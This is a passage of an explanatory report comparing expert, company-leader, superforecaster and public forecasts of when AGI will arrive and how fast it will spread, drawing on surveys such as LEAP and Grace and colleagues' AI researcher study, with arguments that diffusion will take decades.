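# How fast AGI will be built and adopted, compared with what experts and the public expect

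## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Several companies say they intend to build it. Forecasts of when they will succeed range from the next few years to the second half of the century. People disagree just as widely about how quickly AGI would then change the economy. Some think it could take a few years, while others think it could take decades, as it did with electricity. One position is that the transition to transformative AI will be slower than experts predict but faster than the public expects. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

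Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, took a view of this kind in October 2025. In a post reproduced in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), he called his timelines five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of "AI deniers and skeptics". He was comparing himself with partygoers and outspoken sceptics rather than with experts in general and the public, and whether the claim is true depends heavily on whose expectations it refers to.

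As of December 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own) do long stretches of software and research work under human direction. A common measure of their ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. On May 8, 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the time horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80% success. The best figure on April 20 had been 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its researchers had run more experiments per person in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Fortune (2026) noted that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's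 agents completed still needed a human to step in at least once.

### Four comparisons

Building AGI and adopting it are separate events, and each could happen sooner or later than experts or the public expect. The claim therefore contains four predictions, one for each event compared with each group's expectations.

| | Compared with experts | Compared with the public |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | AGI arrives later than experts expect | AGI arrives sooner than the public expects |
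| Adoption | AGI spreads more slowly than experts expect | AGI spreads faster than the public expects |

Let T be the date a milestone arrives, E the date experts expect it and P the date the public expects it. The claim is that E < T < P for milestones in both building and adopting AGI. This can only be true of milestones that the public expects later than experts do. The claim is a bold forecast if E and P are two years apart, but it rules out very little if they are fifty years apart.

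One of these predictions can come true while another fails. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the median answer was 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. The time horizon for 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate from the Mythos figure, it would pass eight hours in early 2027. AI would then reach the milestone sooner than the public expected, as the claim requires, but also sooner than experts expected, which the claim rules out. This calculation is rough because the two horizons may grow at different rates, but the 80% horizon would have to take more than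 two and a half years to double for AI to miss the milestone by the start of 2030.

AGI could also be created years before it is widely adopted. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out, because they are forecasting different things. Radiology is a smaller example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind current AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades, and adds that this growth does not seem to depend on any identified ability at which radiologists outperform AI. If Narayanan is right, Hinton may have been roughly right about the technology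 but badly wrong to advise against training radiologists.

### What counts as AGI

METR's *AGI*, a short factsheet, traces one early definition of the term to 1997 writing on international security. Under that definition, an AGI system could be useful in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

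That wording makes it hard to separate the creation of AGI from its adoption. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter Narayanan writes with Sayash Kapoor, argues that whether an AI system outperforms humans at most valuable work depends on the world as well as on the system. For instance, whether an AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people. Under the charter's definition, slow adoption could therefore delay AGI itself, even if the system in the laboratory were already capable enough.

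Other definitions try to avoid this by testing the system. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts tests that psychologists use on humans. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a severe weakness in storing long-term memories. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much higher standard in its surveys. An AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must also be commercially available, so a system that a company kept to itself would not count.

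*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the definition of AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as both too strict and too lax. The definition requires general robotic abilities, which an AI could lack and still do every desk job, but it doesn't require the AI to work on long projects or come up with new scientific ideas.

These choices can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour. Helen Toner (2026) concludes that people should stop using the word "AGI" and name the milestone they have in mind, such as fully automated AI research. That is good advice for new forecasts, but it does not help much with existing ones, because most surveys of experts and the public asked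 about AGI or something close to it. A comparison with expectations has to use the questions people answered.

"Transformative AI" is defined by its consequences rather than its abilities. Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* for AI that causes a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He wanted the term to be more inclusive than AGI, so that AI with large gaps in its abilities could still qualify. The bar is still very high, and forecasters often take it to mean that economic growth becomes ten times faster. Muehlhauser, writing for the foundation that had adopted the term, said in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

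### From laboratory result to reorganised work

Creation is the development of AI systems with a given ability, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory uses them. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a technology. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a population, including both how many people use the technology and how intensively they use it. A technology can have many users who each use it little. Narayanan gives early figures in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

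Diffusion usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up, then slowing again near saturation. Early on, a technology that will take five years to spread can look much like one that will take thirty, so low use is weak evidence about the eventual pace. People most often compare AI to general-purpose technologies, which are used across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions, with electricity as the standard example.

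Narayanan uses the AI code editor, a program in which developers write software with an AI's help, to illustrate the three stages a technology goes through: invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces the method and the raw ability. In this example, researchers train a large language model, a system that learns from vast amounts of text to produce new text, and find that it can write working code. They track progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of test problems.

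Innovation turns that ability into a product. The editor has to find the relevant files in a large project and present its changes so that a programmer can check them. It also has to be right often enough that checking takes less time than writing the code by hand. A model can do very well on benchmarks and still fail here, because benchmark scores are weak evidence of reliability in daily work. Researchers therefore run uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without the tool.

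Diffusion starts with the first users, in this case individuals who make simple apps for themselves, and researchers can count them with surveys. Adaptation, as Narayanan calls it, comes later, when people and organisations rearrange their work around the tool. A company might have its programmers spend their days specifying and reviewing code, or it might commission small programs that would never have been worth a programmer's time because each serves a single employee. These are the changes that eventually appear in economic statistics, and they tend to need new habits, new job descriptions and sometimes new laws.

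Some of this has already happened inside the AI companies. Fortune reported that several teams at OpenAI no longer hold office hours to help researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. OpenAI is also one of the heaviest users of the agents it develops, and using them speeds up its development of the next ones.

The stages affect one another. Narayanan argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades of practice on roads. Slow adoption would then slow creation. Sarma and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that sufficiently capable systems could help with their own deployment and so shorten the wait between creation and use. Either effect would link the four predictions, so an error about adoption could produce an error about the date of AGI, or the reverse.

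### Date and abruptness

A transition can be slow because it starts late or because it takes a long time once it has started. Suppose AGI arrives in 2045 and remakes the economy in five years, or arrives in 2030 and takes twenty. Both transitions end in 2050, so people who expected either one would give the same answer to a survey that asked only for the end date. But in the first case, workers and governments would have far less time to adjust once the transition began.

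Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considered four scenarios, in which AGI arrives soon or far in the future and the "takeoff" from the first AGI to more powerful successors is slow or fast. He thought an early AGI with a slow takeoff would be safest, partly because a later AGI may take off faster. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more computing power the world will have accumulated, and a new algorithm could use all of it at once. Researchers call this unused capacity a compute overhang. One reader on the forum LessWrong objected that an early AGI would also leave an overhang, because companies would not yet have scaled up their computing as far as they could. Both arguments are plausible, so it is unclear whether an early AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely.

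A "slow" takeoff can still be very fast by ordinary standards. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) slow if it takes decades or centuries, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines takeoff speed by economic growth. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). Annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%, according to AI as Normal Technology, so growth in Christiano's slow takeoff would be more than six times as fast.

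Narayanan and Kapoor deny that sudden effects begin at any threshold of ability. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* partly agrees, describing the first AGI as a point along a continuum. But it predicts that even a transition that starts slowly will probably move quickly in its final stages.

### Which experts

Four groups of experts appear in this debate. 80,000 Hours assesses three of them and finds that each has different weaknesses in forecasting AGI. The leaders of AI companies see unreleased models before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. They also raise money on the strength of their predictions. AI researchers as a wider group have less of this bias, but specializing in one type of algorithm prepares them poorly to judge where the whole field is going. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting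 tournaments, but mostly on near-term events, and their accuracy may not carry over to an unprecedented change. Economists, the group 80,000 Hours leaves out, know most about how technologies raise output and alter jobs, and they usually forecast those effects rather than when AI will gain a particular ability.

Experts in different professions seem to broadly agree about AI progress, at least when they all answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presents the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Superforecasters' predictions were also close to the experts'. The median expert expected significantly less progress than the leaders of the top AI companies did, but much faster progress than the general public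 did.

"Slower than experts predict" can therefore be a cautious or a bold claim, depending on which experts it refers to. In January 2025, company leaders were predicting AGI within two to five years. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert put it at 2050, assuming it comes this century. If AGI arrived in 2035, it would be later than the company leaders predicted but fifteen years earlier than the panel's median forecast.

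## When experts and the public expect AGI and its effects

The leaders of AI companies have given some of the earliest dates for AGI. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That month Sam Altman said AGI would probably come during Donald Trump's second term as president, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly likely to surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and might surpass all humans by 2027 or 2028. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that AI with all the cognitive abilities of humans might be five to ten years away, possibly nearer five. The Forecasting Research Institute collected these statements to compare them with its own expert panel's forecasts.

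The comparison is rough. The leaders described their milestones loosely and mostly gave no probabilities, so "probably" could mean 55% or 90%. Their statements are also more than a year old. Surveys avoid most of these problems, but a small change in a question can move the answer by decades.

### AI researchers and the effect of wording

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. In October 2023, they asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance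 by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents about the "full automation of labour", the point when machines could do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

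Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so the later date should not allow for decades of delay by employers and regulators. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers gave dates 69 years apart for what looks like nearly the same event.

Grace and colleagues do not know why this gap exists. They point out that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues undisrupted. The question about occupations also came at the end of a series. Respondents had already given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking of an especially difficult job may have led them to give a later date for all jobs. The gap exceeded sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023,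 so it is not specific to one survey.

The forecasts also depend on the form of answer requested. Half of the respondents named the years by which they thought a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) in the first group and 34 years away (2057) in the second.

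Another result favours the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 more years to reach that level. This is much closer to the answer about tasks than to the answer about occupations, although human-level performance in one area is easier to achieve than beating humans at everything.

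Reports that quote only the 2047 figure leave out the half of the evidence that points to a later date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, which would give a date between the two. However, the survey is three years old, and researchers who moved their forecast by thirteen years after 2022 may well have moved it again. Sarma and colleagues add that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to tell how well calibrated these forecasts are.

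The median researcher surveyed gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years after high-level machine intelligence is developed, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years.

### What a standing panel of experts expects

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more recent source, LEAP, which collects monthly forecasts that people can later check. The panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

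Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the institute asked its panel about AGI, which it defines demandingly as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen, assuming that it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, on that assumption, a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but an earlier year, 2047.

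People often drop the condition when they repeat these dates, which makes AGI sound closer than the panel thinks it is. Someone who held the median view on every question would see a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and would not reach even odds until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the medians come from different people.

Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much sooner. As of February 2026, they gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. The difference in definitions may not explain the gap, since Metaculus's definition requires robotic abilities that LEAP's does not. The superforecasters and the Metaculus community, which both have some claim to forecasting skill, are therefore about fourteen years apart, or more after accounting for the LEAP condition.

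The Forecasting Research Institute reports forecasts for a nearer milestone, when AI can complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The three groups almost agreed about the end of 2026, when they expected time horizons of 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours respectively, but they disagreed about how fast progress would be after that. The public's forecasts imply that the time horizon will double about every seven years between the end of 2026 and 2037. The experts' forecasts imply a doubling roughly every three years, and the superforecasters' a doubling in a little over one. All of these are slower than the seven-month doubling of the 50% horizon up to 2025, so every group seems to expect progress to slow down, the public most of all.

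The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The average score was 8.06 among experts, 7.89 among superforecasters and 7.25 among the public, up from 7.86, 7.50 and 7.18 when the same people answered nine months earlier, in summer 2025. The public's average barely changed, so the gap between experts and the public grew.

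The institute also lists the Industrial Revolution at level 9, so a score of 9 or 10 is close to what people usually mean by transformative AI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance of a score that high by 2040, which is higher than the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 implied by the median answers. Averages and medians are not strictly comparable, but some panelists probably think AI could transform society before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

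### A flawed question about rapid progress

One of the panel's most quoted results came from a question that many respondents probably misread. In 2025 the institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and reduces years of research to days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress.

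Yarrow Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. The pseudonymous blogger titotal explained how the two can differ in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. To adapt one of the examples, suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. The expert also expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%, well above the 23% chance the expert gives it.

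Panelists may have answered either question, so no one can tell from the 23% what they believed. The institute corrected its report, which now describes the figure as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, saying they can score a forecast of votes in 2030 even if people still disagree then about whether progress was "rapid". They also said that the report's main findings rested on many other questions, and titotal accepted this.

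Bouchard's second objection, which the correction does not address, was that even the "slow" scenario includes a good deal of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected AI to stall had no suitable option, and the choices may have suggested to everyone else that large advances were normal. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This disagreement about the present is a reason to put more weight on questions with measurable answers, such as the one about eight-hour tasks.

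### Growth, jobs and the use of AI

Company leaders expect the effects of AI to be large and quick. Amodei said in May 2025 that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Hassabis has said AI's impact will be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and may come ten times faster.

Economists, on average, think rapid AI progress by 2030 is unlikely. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (company employees and policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They used scenarios like LEAP's, but asked for probabilities directly. The average economist gave a 14% chance to the rapid scenario, 47% to the moderate one and 39% to the slow one. Respondents then forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. The table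 gives their overall forecasts and those that assume rapid progress by 2030.

| Median forecast | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | Share if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

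Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, and 62.6% of adults were in the labour force in January 2025. Population ageing accounts for part of the expected fall in labour force participation. In the rapid scenario, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to AI, or about 10 million jobs. Economists forecast 6% unemployment in that scenario in both 2030 and 2050, while AI experts forecast 8% in 2050.

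These are large changes, but all have historical parallels. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, the groups' median forecasts for growth by 2050 range from 3.5 to 5.3% a year. If transformative AI means growth ten times as fast, or about 30% a year, every group's median forecast falls far short of it. Economists most often explained their forecasts by saying that new technologies take a long time to spread.

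The survey took eight hours to complete on average, so the answers were more considered than those in most polls. But only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted finished it. The interface displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past rates of growth. The sample may also have missed the people in the AI industry with the most extreme expectations.

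#### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Experts may disagree about future growth because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham (2025) argued that they mostly disagree about AI's capabilities. Karger and colleagues tested this by separating variation in the probabilities economists gave the rapid scenario from variation in the growth they expected under it. For example, two economists who give the scenario the same probability but expect it to bring growth of 3% and 6% disagree about economics rather than AI.

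In economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, disagreement about the effects of AI made up 16.1% of the total variation, and disagreement about its progress made up only 0.3%. Over 80% came from each economist's own uncertainty. In their forecasts of the labour force in 2050, disagreement about effects made up about 40% of the variation.

Economists' disagreement about AI progress accounts for little of their disagreement about growth, partly because their median growth forecasts for 2030 differ by only 1.3 points between the slow scenario (2.0%) and the rapid one (3.3%). An economist in the lower quartile gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and one in the upper quartile gave it 20% or more. Moving 13.3 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds less than 0.2 points to expected growth (0.133 × 1.3 ≈ 0.17). By comparison, the middle half of economists' growth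 forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

The result therefore depends on economists expecting rapid AI progress to have modest effects. Among people who thought rapid progress would bring 30% growth, the same disagreement about AI progress would move the forecast by several percentage points. Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate, which includes such people, even if he is wrong about this sample. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different AI abilities within the same scenario, in which case some of the apparent disagreement about economics would be disagreement about AI.

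#### Use by 2030

Adoption forecasts also differ between groups of experts and between surveys. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. The public's median was 10%. Experts expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters.

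The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI to assist with 10.1% of work hours in 2030, which is nearly identical to the public's forecast in LEAP and far below the LEAP experts' forecast. LEAP found no systematic difference between economists and other experts, so profession probably doesn't fully explain the gap between the two expert groups. The surveys used different samples and started from different estimates of current use (3.35% in Karger and colleagues' survey). The economists expected AI to assist with 40% of work hours by 2050.

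### Whether the public expects AGI later than experts do

In LEAP's first three rounds, the public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. Older American surveys gave the opposite result.

In 2018 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 2,000 Americans how likely machines were to perform almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human by various dates. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports median answers of 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. The Americans' answers gave a 50% chance by 2026 when combined using the method Grace and colleagues had applied to AI researchers' answers in 2016, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

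In 2023 the Sentience Institute asked a nationally representative sample of Americans how soon various kinds of AI would exist. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence. If those answers represent the public, AGI would have had to exist by 2025 to arrive sooner than the public expected.

Swedes were much more doubtful in 2024. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed a random sample of 4,046 adults, of whom 1,026 responded. Only 28.4% of respondents believed that AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans, and about one in eight expected this within ten years. Because most answered "never", there is no median expected date, and AGI would come sooner than the typical respondent expected if it came at all.

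#### Definitions

The American and Swedish respondents were judging very different things. The Sentience Institute did not define its terms, and its respondents placed AGI three years before human-level AI, so they evidently did not take AGI to mean AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some may have thought that ChatGPT, which had been available for less than about a year, was already close to "general".

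GovAI gave a definition, but it was easier to meet than the one AI researchers had received, because machines only had to beat the median human at almost all tasks. GovAI doubted that this explained a gap of 35 years, citing a 2017 pilot survey in which Americans gave "human-level AI" a 44% chance of arriving by 2027. But the pilot asked about AI as intelligent as an average human, which is also much easier to achieve than AI that beats workers at every task, so it does little to rule out the definition as a cause.

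The Swedish question was close to the one about occupations that led AI researchers to answer 2116, and Fors Connolly and colleagues think this wording may have made their respondents more sceptical. Another result supports this, since more Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than expected machines that could do every job. That makes little sense if respondents were thinking about general ability, but it is understandable if "all types of jobs" made them think of nurses and plumbers.

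#### Questions and samples

The form of the Swedish question also pushed people towards "never". Respondents had to say whether AI would or would not lead to each outcome, so someone who saw a 40% chance of human-level AI would presumably have answered no. GovAI asked for probabilities, so people who were unsure could give a middling figure. GovAI's median of 54% may partly come from respondents who had no view and settled near 50%. But AI researchers gave later forecasts when asked for probabilities at set dates, so this format probably did not make the American public's date too early.

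The samples also differ. The Swedish survey had a random sample but a response rate of 25%. LEAP's public sample consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in earlier research. The institute reweights the sample to resemble the American population, but the participants' views on AI may still not be typical. None of these surveys included the same question for the public in both 2018 and 2026, so the results can't show whether Americans have become more doubtful or have answered harder questions.

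A study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which GovAI describes, avoids some of these problems by surveying both experts and non-experts. The median non-expert expected high-level machine intelligence by 2039, and the median AI expert expected it by 2061. However, the non-experts were readers of a news article about AI, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

Even recent surveys do not consistently show that the public expects less from AI than experts do. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the public gave the rapid scenario an 18% chance, while economists gave it 14% and superforecasters 13%. The public also expected higher growth in the late 2040s than either group did. The best evidence that the public expects slower progress comes from LEAP's questions about measurable milestones, such as eight-hour tasks and AI-assisted work hours. LEAP asked experts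 and the public the same questions, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap.

### Expectations compared

The dates below refer to different milestones, so different dates do not always mean that forecasters disagree. Except for the statements of company leaders, each date is either a median or the point at which a combined forecast reaches 50% probability.

| Group | When AGI or a similar milestone arrives | Use or effects |
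|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, 2024–2025 | Between the end of 2025 and 2035, depending on the leader | Unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years (Amodei) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 for every task; 2116 for every occupation | 80% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years of machines surpassing humans at every task |
| Metaculus forecasters, February 2026 | 2033 | – |
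| LEAP experts, 2025–2026 | AGI in 2050, if it comes this century; eight-hour tasks in 2030 | AI assists with 18% of work hours in 2030 |
| Superforecasters, 2025–2026 | AGI in 2047, if it comes this century; eight-hour tasks in 2028 | Annual growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s |
| Economists, 2025–2026 | 14% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 | AI assists with 10% of work hours in 2030; annual growth of 2.5% in the late 2040s |
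| American public, 2018 | 2026 | – |
| American public, 2023 | AGI in 2025; human-level AI and superintelligence in 2028 (terms undefined) | – |
| Swedish public, 2024 | 28% expect AI ever to do all jobs as well as humans | 41% expect a major rise in unemployment |
| American public, 2025–2026 | Eight-hour tasks in 2037; 18% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030 | AI assists with 10% of work hours in 2030; annual growth of 2.8% in the late 2040s |

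## The case for a transition that takes decades

Economists who expect modest growth from AI most often argue that new technologies spread slowly. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists at Princeton, argued this in detail in the original *AI as Normal Technology* essay in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which they describe as their median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had very large effects, but only as people and institutions adjusted to them.

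### Why each stage takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that different things limit the invention of AI methods, the making of products, early adoption and the later reorganisation of work. Faster progress in one stage may therefore do little to speed up the others.

Turning a method into a product can be quick when a computer can simulate the task. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because developers could not safely put large numbers of unproven cars on the road. Mistakes in booking travel or answering customers are less serious than a crash, but still too serious to let an AI learn freely by trial and error. Much of the knowledge in an organisation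 is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benchmarks reveal little about this work because they measure progress in methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam tests knowledge of the law more than the skills of a practising lawyer. AI that prepared legal filings would change the profession far more than AI that sorted legal requests by area of law, but sorting is much easier to test because each request has a correct answer.

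Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, described an AI agent with 70% accuracy. If it always succeeds at the same 70 tasks out of 100, a company can give it those 70 and have people do the rest. If it fails unpredictably three times in ten on any task, someone has to check all its work. The agent benchmarks that his team examined would give it the same score in either case. The team measured reliability separately, including whether agents perform consistently and can tell when they have failed. Among models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. This is good evidence that benchmarks have overstated how useful agents are. But reliability is a property of the AI, so this source of delay could shrink quickly if developers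 learned to improve it.

Even a reliable product changes little until organisations rearrange their work around it, as factory owners had to do with electricity. Some changes also require many parties to act together. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the consequences of failing to modernise it are now obvious. They add that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks AI does well. Regulation or other outside constraints often hold up the steps that remain slow.

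These delays also repeat, because developers find out what to fix by watching people use their products. Suppose, for illustration, that each round of development and use takes two years, including six months of AI research, and that an industry needs ten rounds. Making the research instantaneous would shorten the transition from 20 years to 15. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved. Their argument would be weaker if AI could also shorten the other eighteen months of each round.

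They have another reason to doubt that AI will automate most of the economy at once. Automating a task makes it cheap, and people then concentrate on tasks that machines can't yet do, including new ones. The economically valuable tasks therefore keep changing as AI improves.

### Safety-critical work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* lists malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation among the things that discourage doctors from leaving decisions to a chatbot. Most American doctors in one survey used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. New treatments face a longer delay, since clinical trials often require thousands of people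 and take 10 to 15 years. A better AI model can suggest a drug sooner, but the drug's long-term effects on patients will still take just as long to appear.

Some medical software avoids such delays. The health software company Epic sells a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted it since 2017. The tool did not need review by the US Food and Drug Administration. A study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found that it performed poorly.

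The FDA's authority does not extend to administrative software, wellness apps or many of the systems that advise doctors, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). A mental health chatbot can therefore reach millions of people without evidence that it is safe. Developers also update some tools weekly or daily, so the version tested in a conventional trial may no longer exist by the time the trial ends. Hospitals can adopt a tool without a trial where no one requires one.

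FDA review has not stopped developers from bringing medical AI products to market either. City Journal reports that the number of approved AI applications, most of them for reading scans, rose from roughly 40 to more than 1,200 in ten years. Approvals don't measure how much hospitals use these products, but regulation seems to slow medical software much less than it slows new drugs.

### Crawford's argument from earlier transitions

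Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, also concluded in 2024 that the AI transition would probably take decades. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Someone who predicted then that engines would replace horses would have been right, but farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later.

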